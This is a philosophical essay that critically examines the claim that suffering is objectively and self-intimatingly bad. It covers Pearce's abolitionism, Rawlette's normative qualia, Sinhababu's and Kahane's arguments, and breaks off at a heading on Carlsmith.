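# Hedonic value realism and the claim that suffering is self-intimatingly bad

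## What does it mean to call suffering self-intimatingly bad?

Hedonic value realism is the view that pleasant experience is objectively good and unpleasant experience objectively bad. On this view, a toothache would still be bad if everyone, including the sufferer, came to believe otherwise. The philosopher David Pearce states the view boldly in *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an interview by William Joy from May of that year. He says that agony and despair are "self-intimatingly bad" and that value and disvalue are objective features of reality. He adds that this "runs counter to the orthogonality thesis", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal.

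Pearce, born in 1959, is best known for his manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995). According to the EA Forum's biography, he and Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. His abolitionist project aims to end suffering in all sentient life through biotechnology, chiefly by rewriting genomes so that differences between degrees of well-being replace pain as motivation.

The abolitionist project does not depend on Pearce's theory of value. Pearce thinks that people of many religious and secular outlooks could support it, and that a life without pain should be no more controversial than surgery without pain. The theory adds a reason to think that people who are indifferent to suffering are missing something. On Pearce's account, most people fail to see that agony is bad for anyone, anywhere, only because evolution built limits on knowledge into us. Abolitionists hope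 that a mind free of those limits would see this and want suffering gone. This is a hope for convergence, meaning that sufficiently intelligent agents would come to share certain final values, in this case the ending of suffering.

### Pain, badness and objectivity

The word "pain" is too broad for this debate because it covers sensory qualities as well as unpleasantness. The pain of a burned hand has a location, an intensity and a stinging or throbbing quality. It is also unpleasant, and its unpleasantness makes it feel bad. Itches, nausea and dizziness are unpleasant too, and so are grief and dread, which have no location in the body. Suffering is experience that is unpleasant overall, whether bodily or emotional.

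Some philosophers use "suffering" more narrowly. Olivier Massin's chapter *Bad by Nature* defends the theory that badness is part of what pain is. He treats a pain as an episode in the body, and suffering as the emotion with which people normally, and fittingly, react to it. Pearce's claim includes despair as well as agony, so it needs the wider sense.

Something is instrumentally bad when it leads to other bad things, as a burn does when it costs someone a week's wages. It is intrinsically bad when it is bad in itself, apart from its effects. Hedonic value realism is about intrinsic badness, and an intrinsically bad thing can still be worth enduring. For example, cleaning a burn hurts but prevents infection. The realist holds that the pain is bad in itself, while the cleaning is good all things considered. Massin also distinguishes what is bad for someone from what is simply bad. In his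 example, Julie's pain is bad for Julie in a way that it is not bad for Paul. Whether it is also bad in a way that should matter to Paul is a separate and important question.

Realists about value think that some value judgments are objectively true, meaning that their truth does not depend on what anyone believes or judges. The badness of pain depends on minds in one way, since without minds there would be no pain. But facts about minds can still be independent of judgment. Whether a woman has a headache, for example, does not depend on what her neighbours believe or on her own theories about headaches. Antirealists deny that there are judgment-independent facts about value. They can hate pain as much as anyone and campaign against it, but they think that people who call it bad are expressing an attitude, saying something whose truth depends on attitudes, or making a mistake.

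Realists disagree about what sort of fact badness is. Naturalists hold that value is part of the describable world, along with feelings and brain states, while non-naturalists hold that it is something further. G. E. Moore and C. D. Broad, both non-naturalists, assumed that pleasantness was a natural attribute and not a kind of value. Massin quotes G. H. von Wright, who called this "a bad mistake" because he thought that calling something pleasant already evaluates it. Pearce, in an answer about consciousness, describes himself as a naturalist, a realist and a physicalist, so he presumably takes badness to be an aspect of the experience and nothing further.

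### What "self-intimating" means

The term "self-intimating" comes from the philosophy of mind, where it has nothing to do with value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* gives the usual definition: a mental state is self-intimating if nobody can be in it without knowing that she is in it. Infallibility is the converse. People are infallible about a state if, whenever they believe by introspection that they are in it, they are. Paul Churchland gives an example that illustrates the difference. Interrogators press a hot iron against a captured spy's back nineteen times and then, without his noticing the switch, use an ice cube. The spy expects another burn and briefly believes he is in pain. If Churchland is right about the spy, people are fallible about pain. Pain could still be self-intimating, because self-intimation rules out being in pain without knowing it but allows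 mistaken beliefs that one is in pain.

Ryle used the word "self-intimating" in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) for a doctrine he wanted to refute. He thought philosophers since Descartes had supposed that a mind cannot help being aware of its own episodes, so that anyone who feels a pain must thereby know that she does. He compared this to phosphorescence. On this doctrine, mental states glow by their own light, and "their existence and their nature are inevitably betrayed to their owner". Pasanek (2010) includes the image in an online collection of metaphors for the mind.

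One of Ryle's objections bears directly on suffering. He argued that to know something is to know *that* something is the case. Good light helps a person see a cheese-rind, but they can see it without recognising that it is a cheese-rind, and more light will not make them recognise it. So even if mental states did light themselves up, this would not explain how their owner comes to know any truths about them. Ryle also pointed out that, through ordinary inattention, a walker deep in an argument may be quite unconscious of the sensations in his blistered heel.

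David Armstrong further developed the idea that a mental state and the awareness of it can occur separately. In the chapter *Introspection* of *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), he treats introspection as an inner sense, a process in which the brain scans itself. On this view, the scan is distinct from the state it scans, so a mental state can occur without being scanned, and a scan can go wrong, as when a man mistakes his fear for anger. Philosophers often cite a later example of his against self-intimation, in which a truck driver on a long night journey suddenly "comes to" and realises that he has been driving competently for some time with no awareness of what he was doing.

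Sydney Shoemaker defended a limited version of the doctrine. He claimed that it is in the nature of certain mental states that anyone who has them, and can think of themselves as having them, will be aware of having them, at least on reflection. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, sets out the argument, which concerns an imaginary man called George. George is fully rational and has the concept of belief, but he can find out about his own beliefs only as an outsider would, by watching what he does. His evidence might then support both that it is raining and that he does not believe it is raining. Because he is rational, he can tell that asserting both together would be absurd, so he will not do it. In general he will ascribe beliefs to himself just when everyone else would. Shoemaker concludes that this "self-blindness" is not a real possibility, and that having a belief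 and being aware of it are not wholly separate. Parrott replies that self-blindness may well be impossible, but the two may still be separate. He argues that rational people have special access to their attitudes because they take those attitudes to depend on their own assessment of reasons.

Neither side of that exchange helps much with pain. People form beliefs in response to reasons, but they don't make up their minds to feel a burn, so that can't be what makes a burn self-intimating. The usual defence appeals instead to acquaintance, which is direct, non-inferential awareness of one's own experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), in its revision of November 2026, reports that few if any philosophers now think that people know about all of their mental states. But it describes the case for direct awareness as most plausible for sensations like pain,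 where many philosophers see no gap between how the state seems and how it is. Some also weaken the doctrine, so that a person in the state always has justification for believing that she is in it, whether or not she forms the belief. Ryle's walker is no great threat to that version, since he only had to attend to his heel, and agony is much harder to overlook than a blister.

So there is a respectable case for the awareness reading of Pearce's phrase, on which nobody can suffer without knowing, or being in a position to know, that she is suffering. But Pearce also wants the value reading, on which nobody can suffer without knowing, or being in a position to know, that her suffering is *bad*. The value reading does not follow from the awareness reading. A person can know that there is water in her glass without knowing that there is H2O in it, although water is H2O. Similarly, she might know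 that she is suffering without knowing that her suffering is bad, even if it is objectively bad. A scalded newborn is presumably in this position, because it lacks the concept of badness. The value reading therefore needs provisos like Shoemaker's, that the sufferer has the concept and stops to reflect.

It also has to deal with Ryle's cheese-rind, since feeling something that is bad seems different from recognising that it is bad. The realist can borrow an argument from Massin, who observes that people do not experience a pain as painful and then also as bad. He infers that the badness is not distinct from the painfulness. If so, there is no second thing for the sufferer to recognise. But I don't think it follows that the sufferer knows the pain is bad. As with water, someone can know a thing under one description without knowing it under another.

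### The Epicurean precedent

The value reading is much older than the vocabulary. Epicurus (341–270 BCE) taught that pleasure is the chief good and pain the chief evil. In Book I of Cicero's *About the Ends of Goods and Evils* (*De Finibus*), the character Torquatus reports that Epicurus saw no need to argue for this. He thought people perceive that pleasure is desirable and pain is to be avoided just as they perceive that fire is hot, snow white and honey sweet, so it is enough to draw their attention to it. Torquatus adds that every newborn animal seeks pleasure and recoils from pain. This is a weaker consideration, because it concerns what animals want, and an antirealist can accept it.

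Epicurus's followers were already divided about the comparison with fire. Some added that the mind also grasps that pain is bad, through a notion naturally present in it. Others thought the school needed its own arguments, because many philosophers had given reasons for denying that pain is an evil. Torquatus says he agrees with this last group.

Warren (2008), in *Just feel it*, takes Torquatus to hold the direct-perception view himself, which is hard to reconcile with that remark, but he raises a good question about what the comparison is supposed to prove. Honey was a favourite example of the ancient sceptics. The sceptic Timon would accept that honey appears sweet but would not assert that it is sweet. The sceptics' worry is that the same honey may taste different to different people, and it is not obvious how this applies to the question whether pleasure as such is worth choosing. Warren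 suggests that the opponent is someone who finds some pleasures worth choosing and others not, and who therefore suspends judgment about pleasure in general. Torquatus can reply that people reject a pleasure only because of the pains that follow from it, and accept a pain only for the sake of greater pleasure or to escape worse pain. This reply relies on the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental value, and it does not answer a modern antirealist who follows Timon more directly, granting that agony seems bad but declining to assert that it is.

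### Five claims

Pearce's short phrase carries a lot, and the hope for convergence rests on at least five separate claims.

1. The felt-quality claim: unpleasantness is a way that experience feels.
2. The value claim: this felt quality is intrinsically and objectively bad.
3. The disclosure claim: having the experience reveals its badness to whoever has it.
4. The impartiality claim: the badness gives everyone a reason to prevent or end the experience, and not only the person who has it. Philosophers call such a reason agent-neutral.
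5. The motivation claim: whoever fully grasps the badness will care about it.

Suppose a cook spills boiling oil on her forearm. According to the felt-quality claim, her experience has a dreadful quality of its own, beyond her wanting it to stop. Attitude theorists disagree and think the burn is unpleasant because she dislikes it. An antirealist can accept the felt-quality claim, describe the feeling vividly and drive the cook to hospital, but still deny that there is an objective fact about the feeling's badness.

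A realist who adds the value claim need not think that the cook learns of the badness by having the pain. People may instead work out that such pain is bad afterwards, by reflecting on what it is like. Torquatus leans toward this view, since he calls for argument. Massin's theory also allows it, since he holds that pain is bad by its very nature but that Julie's pain can be bad for her without her experiencing it as bad.

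The disclosure claim is the same as the value reading of "self-intimating". Pablo's EA Forum wiki entry *Introspective hedonism* defines introspective hedonism as the view that people can know the intrinsic value of hedonic experience directly by introspection. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette has tried to explain how this could be so by arguing that some felt qualities simply are goodness or badness. If this is right, the cook knows that her pain is bad, but she may know only that it is bad for her. It does not follow that the dishwasher across the kitchen has any reason to do something about it. Epicurean ethics roughly combined the view that people know directly that their pain is bad with the view that it is bad only for them. When Torquatus explains why an ancestor of his sentenced his own son to death, he appeals to military discipline and the safety of the citizens, on which the ancestor's own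 safety depended.

Even if the dishwasher has a reason to help and admits it, he may still stand there. He may be too depressed to care about anything, or he may hate the cook and enjoy the sight while conceding that he ought not to. A defender of the motivation claim will answer that such a man does not *fully* grasp how bad the burn is. That may be true, but the defender needs an independent test of full grasp. If nobody counts as grasping the badness until he cares, the motivation claim is true by definition and can't be used to predict what a well-informed mind would do.

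The convergence abolitionists hope for requires all five claims. Without the felt-quality claim, minds with different likes and dislikes might have no common object to discover, and without the value claim there would be no fact about its badness. If the disclosure claim failed for some mind, that mind could know exactly how agony feels and miss that it is bad. It might still learn this, but from argument rather than from acquaintance with suffering. If the impartiality claim were false, an agent might learn only to avoid its own pain, and if the motivation claim were false, it might learn that everyone's pain matters and do nothing. Someone who gave each claim a probability of 0.8, conditional on the ones before it, would give all five together a probability of about 0.33. The practical project depends less on these claims. A person who rejects the motivation claim can still be an abolitionist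 and a realist about value, but she will not expect knowledge alone to make everyone else an abolitionist.

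## How could a feeling be an objective value?

The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette has tried to establish the felt-quality, value and disclosure claims with a single idea, that badness is literally a feeling. Philosophers call the felt quality of an experience, such as the way red looks or salt tastes, a "quale" (plural "qualia"). Rawlette thinks that intrinsic goodness and badness are qualia too, and calls them normative qualia. She first presented the theory in her doctoral dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (Hewitt, 2008), which she later turned into a book, *The Feeling of Value* (Rawlette, 2016).

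Rawlette came to her view through an objection to other realists. Richard Boyd, for example, holds that goodness is identical with a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, much as water is identical with H2O. Research might discover this, though nobody could learn it from the meaning of the word "good". Rawlette objects that chemists could discover the structure of water only because they already knew how to find some, by looking for a clear, tasteless liquid. Boyd has not said what goodness looks or feels like, so researchers cannot identify what to study. She concludes that a realist has to explain what people have in mind when they think of goodness, and how things in the world can fit that idea regardless of what anyone judges. The realist must also explain how people find out which things fit it, and why they so often get this wrong.

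### A feeling that is badness

Rawlette begins with pain, which she thinks is normally a compound of bodily sensations and a feeling of badness. The two can separate. People who take morphine often report that their pain is still there but that they no longer care about it, and some brain operations have the same effect. Soland's *Pain Intensities* cites a 2013 study by Valentini and colleagues in which hypnotic suggestion altered how unpleasant a pain was independently of the sensation's intensity.

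So it is reasonable to count two components, but the patients' reports fit two different accounts of what the bad component is. The philosopher Richard Hall uses the same cases to argue that unpleasantness is only dislike, a separate mental state that can disappear while the feel of the pain stays the same. Rawlette replies that Hall assumes what he needs to prove, because the distress that disappears may itself be something felt.

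She finds the same badness in disgust, fear, grief and despair. Someone who hates olives at first and later loves them may have much the same taste sensations both times. On her view, the disgusting part was the bad feeling that the saltiness and texture used to cause. She also cites the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who reviewed evidence that grief and loneliness share some of the neural pathways behind the unpleasantness of bodily pain. Opiates, which stop people minding their pain, also calm animals distressed by separation. These findings make a shared feeling somewhat more likely, but one brain region can take part in many different experiences.

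Michel Cabanac's experiments bear on the question more directly. He and his colleagues asked people to rate how pleasant or unpleasant they found combinations of two stimuli, such as sweetness with sourness or cold with fatigue, and then let them adjust one of the two. People tended to choose the combinations with the highest total rating. The pattern also held when they traded pain against money, or the discomfort of cold against a video game. Rawlette grants that this does not prove that the ratings reflect a common feeling. A couple can rank a holiday against a new roof even though the two do not feel alike, and strength of preference would produce a common scale just as well.

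Many philosophers introspect and find no feeling common to all pleasant experiences. Alan Fuchs, for example, could detect nothing that the sound of a rock band shares with the taste of a great wine. Rawlette's best answer borrows Shelly Kagan's suggestion that pleasantness may be a dimension of experience, as volume is a dimension of sound. Pleasantness then need not be a separate feeling within an experience, just as a trumpet's loudness is not an extra sound alongside the notes.

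An antirealist could accept everything up to this point, but Rawlette's next claim is bolder. She holds that when a burn feels unpleasant, "the feeling itself is badness", not a representation of badness that exists somewhere else. People often treat a bad feeling as a sign that something else is bad, as when fear warns of danger, but she considers this use secondary. Her evidence that the feeling itself is bad is that bad feelings need not be about anything. People sometimes feel sad for no reason they can identify, and electrical stimulation of parts of the temporal lobes can produce a dread that patients cannot explain. If only the objects of feelings were bad, there would be nothing bad about such a dread. This is decent evidence that some unpleasant feelings lack an object, but an antirealist can still say that the patients disliked the dread and that its badness consists only in that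 dislike.

On this account, when people call an action or a food bad, they are usually projecting a feeling onto whatever caused it. Two people may see the same couple with many children. One approves of large families and feels pleasure, while the other disapproves and feels displeasure. Their judgments determine which feeling each has but, according to Rawlette, do not make the pleasure good or the displeasure bad.

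Rawlette also claims that children learn what badness is by feeling pain, fear and sadness, just as they learn what redness is by seeing red. Crispin Wright had denied that there is any raw moral experience of this sort. He argued that if a small child is upset at seeing a jockey whip his horse, this counts as moral disapproval only if the child already understands the whipping in a certain way. Rawlette agrees about disapproval, but replies that the thundering hooves might frighten the child, and that the fright would already feel bad. In her view, more complicated ideas, such as being bad for one person but good for another, build on this basic idea of badness. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things that intrinsically matter*, she says that people without any such feelings might still desire things and seek them, but would lack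 the idea of something that justifies the desire.

If the concept of intrinsic badness gets its content from this feeling, then "this felt badness is intrinsically bad" is a conceptual truth, somewhat as it is a conceptual truth that scarlet things are red. This supports the disclosure claim. A person can have the concepts of water and H2O without ever connecting them, but Rawlette thinks that the felt quality and intrinsic badness involve only one concept. On her view, a sufferer who has that concept needs only to notice what her experience is like to know that it is intrinsically bad.

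A realist has to explain moral error, and she does so by saying that layers of association obscure the value of feelings, so noticing it takes work. If people can overlook a feeling's badness in this way, it is self-intimating only in the weaker sense that they are in a position to know it.

### Objective, but only in minds

Rawlette calls this badness objective because it is judgment-independent. She avoids the more common term "mind-independent" because pleasure and pain exist only in minds. If a Stoic judges that a burn is not an evil, but it still feels bad to him, his experience is bad and he is mistaken.

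The antirealist R. M. Hare asked his readers to imagine two worlds in which people care about exactly the same things, but only one of which has objective values built into its fabric. He could see no difference between the two worlds and concluded that objective values would be idle. Rawlette answers that people are part of the fabric of the world. If the badness of a burn is the way it feels, nobody could remove the badness and leave the burn feeling the same.

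Rawlette makes a similar reply to J. L. Mackie's argument from queerness. Mackie thought that objective values would have to be very strange, with "to-be-pursuedness" built into them, and that people would need a special faculty to detect them. Rawlette answers the worry about detection well. If badness is a felt quality, people know about it the way they know that something looks red to them, through ordinary awareness of their own experience, and they need no separate moral sense.

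The strangeness is harder to remove, because to-be-pursuedness is still an odd property even when it is located in something as familiar as a feeling. Rawlette describes normative qualia as running from extreme "ought-not-to-be-ness" to extreme "ought-to-be-ness", and says that the bad ones give people a judgment-independent reason to avoid or end them. The look of red gives no one such a reason. She could reply that consciousness is already puzzling, but accepting one mystery doesn't commit anyone to accepting another. *Evaluative Realism and the Argument from Queerness* (Townend, 2020) proposes that realists avoid Mackie's objection by claiming only that some things are good or bad, and making no claims about reasons or obligations. Rawlette can't do this, because she wants the feeling to justify action and eventually to support utilitarianism.

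Simon Blackburn raises a related difficulty. He argues that if morality consisted in perceiving qualities, a culture could perceive them perfectly and pay them no attention. Rawlette thinks that unpleasantness is different, because people who feel it, and have no competing motive, will want it to stop. This is plausible as psychology, but a craving also moves a smoker to smoke, and that does not show that there is an objective reason to smoke.

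### Is it more than a disposition to avoid?

All this assumes that badness is something people feel. Austen Clark's *Painfulness Is Not a Quale* (2005) defends a rival account. Clark accepts that pain has special sensory qualities but observes that it typically brings other things too, including anguish and a desire for it to stop. He thinks its painfulness consists in aversion, and argues that the same sensation could be more or less painful depending on the preferences that accompany it. On his account, painfulness is therefore a relation between a sensation and a person's motives. It can't be a quale, because he defines qualia so that what makes two of them the same can't be explained in terms of behaviour or function, and he thinks aversion can be explained that way.

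Rawlette replies that Clark has missed two possibilities. Aversion might be necessary for pain but not sufficient, with felt badness also required. Or the aversion that matters might itself be felt, as she is inclined to believe. Clark's argument does not refute her, because preferences may change how painful a sensation is by changing how much felt badness comes with it. Her reply does not show that felt badness exists, so she uses cases to argue for that.

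She imagines a woman who smiles and sighs when someone pricks her with a pin, and asks for more. The woman is in great pain and desperate for the pricking to stop, but she cannot make her behaviour match what she feels. The case is easy to imagine, and it shows that feeling pain is different from behaving as if in pain. But it does little to undermine Clark's view, because the woman still wants the pricking to stop, and that is the sort of motive he has in mind.

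Rawlette thinks a milder version has happened. C. W. Sem-Jacobsen stimulated people's brains through implanted electrodes, and one subject smiled and laughed when he stimulated a supposed pleasure region. One day she suddenly became angry, said she was fed up and told him she did not enjoy the stimulations at all. This is the weakest of the cases. She may have enjoyed the earlier sessions and then grown tired of them. Even if she never enjoyed them, her complaint is as much a sign of aversion as of a bad feeling.

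Spinal reflexes are better evidence that avoidance can occur without anything unpleasant. People with a severed spinal cord may pull a leg away from a harmful stimulus and report no pain, even though the movements can look like a deliberate choice of escape route. But Rawlette concedes that these movements come from the spinal cord, and that a defender of dispositions could require the disposition to be based in the brain.

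Rawlette therefore appeals to newborns, who do not understand cause and effect and so cannot plan an escape. For a while they cry only by reflex, yet most people believe that they feel pain. She also imagines a paralysed adult with the same mental limits. These examples count strongly against the idea that the badness of pain consists in planning to escape it, but much less against the idea that it consists in simply disliking what is happening, which a baby could do without thinking about the future. Rawlette says that the examples are not conclusive, and Sharon Street, one of her dissertation advisers, holds that the badness of pain does depend on the sufferer's attitude.

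Rawlette also makes a more general argument from how people make decisions. Patients with blindsight, who have lost conscious vision, may be able to walk around furniture they cannot describe. She infers that conscious decision-making depends on information that appears in experience. Seeing a lion is of little use to people who do not also register that the lion is bad for them, so she expects the brain's evaluation to have its own feel.

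In a later summary of the theory, *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* (2023), Rawlette responds to the objection that any signal would do, even one that was not bad in itself. She cites the experience of Paul Brand, a doctor who worked with leprosy patients. The disease had left them unable to feel pain in their hands and feet. Brand developed gloves and socks with pressure sensors that warned them when they were harming themselves, but the warnings did not stop them. He and his colleagues then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, but the patients preferred to switch it off.

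Brand's failure is better evidence than the imagined cases, because it suggests that a neutral signal cannot easily replace hurting. O'Sullivan and Schroer (2012) similarly argue in *Painful Reasons* that pain has its effects because it hurts, and not the other way around, although they also raise problems for the qualia theory. An attitude theorist has a simpler account of Brand's patients, which is that they disliked the pain and did not much mind the warnings. Corns, in *Unpleasantness, Motivational Oomph, and Painfulness*, draws on neurobiological and behavioural evidence to argue that unpleasantness and motivational force can each occur without the other. If this is right, Clark is wrong to suppose that unpleasantness is simply a motive to avoid. But it also undermines Rawlette's suggestion that the feeling motivates people by its nature.

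Even refuting Clark completely would establish only the felt-quality claim. Mitchell, in *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?*, treats it as a plain fact of experience that pains are normally unpleasant. He thinks it is arguably also a fact that they are bad for their subjects apart from any effects, but that this is harder to show. Rawlette hopes to show it largely through a definition.

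### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that definitions of this kind must fail. Suppose someone defines "good" as "pleasant", and a woman enjoys hearing that her rival has lost his job. She can still sensibly ask, "This is pleasant, but is it good?" If the two words meant the same, she would only be asking whether something pleasant is pleasant. Moore thought any proposed definition would leave a similar question open. In a more recent version of the argument, Allan Gibbard considers whether a denial makes sense. "Not everything pleasant is good" sounds coherent, whereas "not everything pleasant is pleasant" does not.

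The argument is not decisive, because a definition can be correct without being obvious. Moore later admitted that his supposed proofs were fallacious. Rawlette still accepts that the question feels open, and she offers two explanations for this.

One explanation is that "good" covers results as well as intrinsic value. The woman may be wondering what spite will do to her character, and she can't find that out by thinking about the word "pleasant". In Rawlette's example, the nice taste of cough medicine is bad if it leads a child to drink a large quantity. Rawlette's other explanation is that people confuse what a feeling is like with their feelings about it. Someone who grew up hearing sermons against pleasure may be uneasy at the word itself, and it is hard to think about a torturer's enjoyment without thinking about his victim. People then mistake the badness of these associations for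 a property of the pleasure.

Rawlette expects readers to see the incoherence once they set such distractions aside. She asks them to consider the statement that all unpleasant experiences are "intrinsically, unqualifiedly good". If someone said this sincerely, she thinks, people would wonder what the speaker meant by "good".

These explanations work well for spite and sadism but less well for suffering. Suppose the cook with boiling oil on her forearm is an antirealist. She is not thinking about scars or anything a preacher told her. She attends to the burn, agrees that it feels dreadful, and asks whether it is a fact, regardless of what anyone judges, that this ought not to be happening. Her question still seems open, and neither explanation applies to it.

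Rawlette's test sentence also doesn't prove enough. If it is a conceptual truth that unpleasantness is intrinsically bad, then it is incoherent to say that unpleasantness is *neither* good nor bad in itself. Antirealists say something very like this when they deny that there are any judgment-independent values, without sounding confused about the words. Gibbard could also call the extreme sentence crazy without calling it incoherent. He says the same about an imaginary man who thinks, for no further reason, that it is good to clasp his hands.

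Another difficulty is that Rawlette told 80,000 Hours that if she has any doubt about her view, it concerns love. She is drawn to the idea that truly caring for another person has a value beyond the pleasure it gives to either of them. She suspects that this is only a strong preference, but she allows that it might be true in some way that human beings can't conceive of. If "intrinsically good" simply meant having a certain felt quality, it would be hard to see what possibility she was allowing for. In her dissertation, she argues that most people who value such things for their own sake project a good feeling onto its object, as they may project the green of their experience onto the grass. That explanation is less convincing in Rawlette's own case, because she developed the theory.

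### What the definition adds

If "bad" is just a name for the quality that burns, nausea and grief have in common, then felt badness is trivially bad. The antirealist cook can agree, since she never denied that her arm feels dreadful, but she hasn't yet learned of any objective reason to end the pain. If "bad" instead means what Rawlette wants it to mean, then anything bad ought not to be happening, and its badness justifies people in avoiding it. Badness in this sense would be an objective value, but whether any feeling is bad in this sense is a substantial question that a definition can't answer.

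Religious experience offers a comparison. A pilgrim at a shrine has an overwhelming feeling of holiness, and perhaps people first got the idea of the holy from such feelings. If someone defined holiness as that feeling, it would be a conceptual truth that the feeling is holy, but it would not follow that anyone ought to worship.

Rawlette would say that pain is different, because "ought not to be happening" is part of how it feels. She imagines a scientist listing all the qualities in human experience. After recording the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist is left with two qualities that she can describe only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette concludes that an accurate description of these qualities has to be normative. The scientist's choice of words is weak evidence for this. People call some pains "sharp", and might struggle to describe them otherwise, but those pains are not literally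 sharp. "Bad" might likewise be just the most convenient word for a quality that nearly everyone wants to be rid of. Rawlette knows that feeling bad and being morally bad look like separate senses of the word, and she deliberately identifies them, but she needs to give some support for doing so.

Rawlette claims that the raw feel is normative, and she writes that this claim rests purely on the quality of the feel, not on any further argument. So the definition gives no independent support for the value claim. It only puts into words what the feeling is supposed to reveal. Someone who attends closely to her pain and finds only that it is awful and that she wants it to stop will learn nothing more from the meaning of "bad". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, among others, doubts that introspection can show as much as Rawlette needs.

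## Does introspection show that suffering is bad?

The best case for trusting introspection on this question starts from how badly people do at other moral judgments. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, argues that people should give up every moral belief except the belief that pleasure is good and displeasure bad, together with whatever follows from it. He agrees with his critics that hedonism is counterintuitive, but thinks this counts for little, because his argument starts out as a case for distrusting moral beliefs of every kind:

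1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is mistaken.
2. People disagree widely about morality.
3. Where error about a topic is widespread, people should keep only those beliefs about it that come from reliable processes.
4. If error about morality is widespread, no process for forming moral beliefs is reliable.

The first two premises imply that moral error is widespread. All four together imply that people should abandon all their moral beliefs. Sinhababu accepts the first three but rejects the fourth, because he thinks people can reliably learn one moral truth by introspecting on how their experience feels.

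Sinhababu's most vivid evidence of disagreement comes from the *Odyssey*. After Odysseus kills his wife's suitors, his son Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with the suitors. Their deaths get little attention on the way to a happy ending, and no character thinks they call for revenge. Sinhababu also mentions slavery, genocide and the treatment of animals. He answers the objection that people in other times merely had false factual beliefs by arguing that such beliefs are often rationalisations, as when a man who already thinks that men should rule women easily believes that women are less rational.

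Sinhababu argues that if human beings in general have many false moral beliefs, each person should suspect that she does too. He compares this to believing that you have an appendix. Most people have no direct evidence that they have one, but they have good reason to believe it because other people have turned out to have one.

In support of premise 4, Sinhababu argues that ordinary moral intuition produces most moral beliefs, so if a great many of those beliefs are false, intuition must be unreliable about morality. This holds even if intuition works well in mathematics, just as testimony is generally reliable but a compulsive gambler's testimony about the next spin of the roulette wheel is not. However, a process that produces only a small share of moral beliefs, as introspection does, could still be reliable.

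Even Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the philosophers most sceptical about introspection, concedes that people can reliably tell whether they are in serious pain. Sinhababu thinks that just as someone looking at a lemon can attend to her experience of yellow and recognise that it is bright, someone enjoying a meal can attend to her pleasure and recognise that it is good. He also thinks that when a pain suddenly begins, she can tell that her experience has become worse. He reports that he occasionally doubts that pleasure is good, but that eating or drinking something tasty convinces him again. If other people judge their pleasures to be bad, he attributes this to a process other than introspection, such as guilt about sex.

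Sinhababu's *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* (2023) restates the argument in terms of probability. If a process has produced 1,000 beliefs and 954 of them are true, someone who knows nothing else about one of these beliefs should give it a probability of 95.4 per cent. Introspection has a good record with nonmoral beliefs, such as the belief that experiences of sound have volume, so Sinhababu infers that it is probably also right about value. Galileo made a similar inference when he trusted his telescope about the moons of Jupiter because it had shown distant things on Earth accurately.

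But Sinhababu's own example of the gambler seems to weaken this inference. If a process can succeed on one topic and fail on another, then introspection's success with loudness is weak evidence that it succeeds with value. He can reply that disagreement has shown moral intuition to be unreliable, and that nothing similar has shown this about introspection. Yet people who introspect also disagree. In a comment on *New Guest Essays on Hedonism*, which announced the 2023 essay, Michael St. Jules points out that some moral antirealists attend to their pleasures and still don't believe that pleasure is good. The same is true of tranquilists, who think that what matters is freedom from craving and discontent. But tranquilists think suffering is bad, so there is less disagreement about suffering than about pleasure.

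It is also unclear whether the belief that suffering is bad comes from introspection. Sinhababu holds that unpleasant emotions such as horror and guilt lead people to judge things bad, and he considers this process unreliable. Suppose a woman with a toothache feels awful and judges that her pain is bad. She may have learned by introspection only that it feels awful, and judged it bad through the process Sinhababu considers unreliable.

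Even if the argument succeeded, it would not persuade an antirealist, because Premise 1 assumes that moral disagreements concern objective facts. Sinhababu says he is setting aside theories that deny this. His argument shows at most that if people have any moral knowledge, it begins with pleasure and pain.

### Feeling pain for the first time

A person in agony does not seem to infer that her agony is bad from her past accuracy in judging loudness. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic value*, argues more simply that experience itself provides evidence that pain is intrinsically bad. Kahane (2010), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, tries to isolate what the experience adds, using an argument modelled on Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When Mary leaves and sees colours, she seems to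 learn something new.

Suppose a neurologist has never felt pain. She knows which nerves carry the signals, how people in pain behave and how much they want it to stop. Then she puts her hand on a hot stove. She certainly learns what pain is like. In his normative knowledge argument, Kahane claims that she also learns something about value, namely that there is reason to avoid this feeling.

Kahane argues against internalism about practical reasons, the view that a person's reasons depend on her own desires. Before the burn, the neurologist did not know what pain was like, so she could hardly have had a desire about that particular feeling. Yet when she feels it, she seems not only to acquire a new dislike but to discover a reason to get rid of the pain. An internalist can reply that a person's reasons depend on what she would want if she were well informed, and that the neurologist has just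 become better informed.

This supports the disclosure claim more directly than Sinhababu's induction does. Unlike a scalded newborn, the neurologist already had the concept of badness. She may also have already believed on other people's word that pain is bad, but now she seems to see for herself why it is.

But Kahane's neurologist learns how pain feels, desperately wants it to stop, and finally understands why everyone else avoids it, all at once. An antirealist can explain her sense of discovery by these changes alone. *Can Neuroscientists Test a New Physicalist Mind/Body View* raises a similar objection to Jackson's argument. Mary's discovery refutes physicalism only if knowing what an experience is like is not part of physical knowledge, and Jackson needs to argue for that. Kahane's argument likewise works only if the neurologist discovers something beyond the feeling and her reaction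 to it.

Someone who tastes durian for the first time might likewise say that now she knows why people call it disgusting. Sinhababu himself says that truths about what is delicious are not objective, because they depend on people's tastes, and the same presumably goes for what is disgusting. Kahane could answer that the taster knows other people enjoy durian, whereas the neurologist can't imagine anyone for whom *this* would be fine. The cases do differ in that way, but this may only reflect how widely people share the aversion to pain.

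### Carlsmith's dilemma

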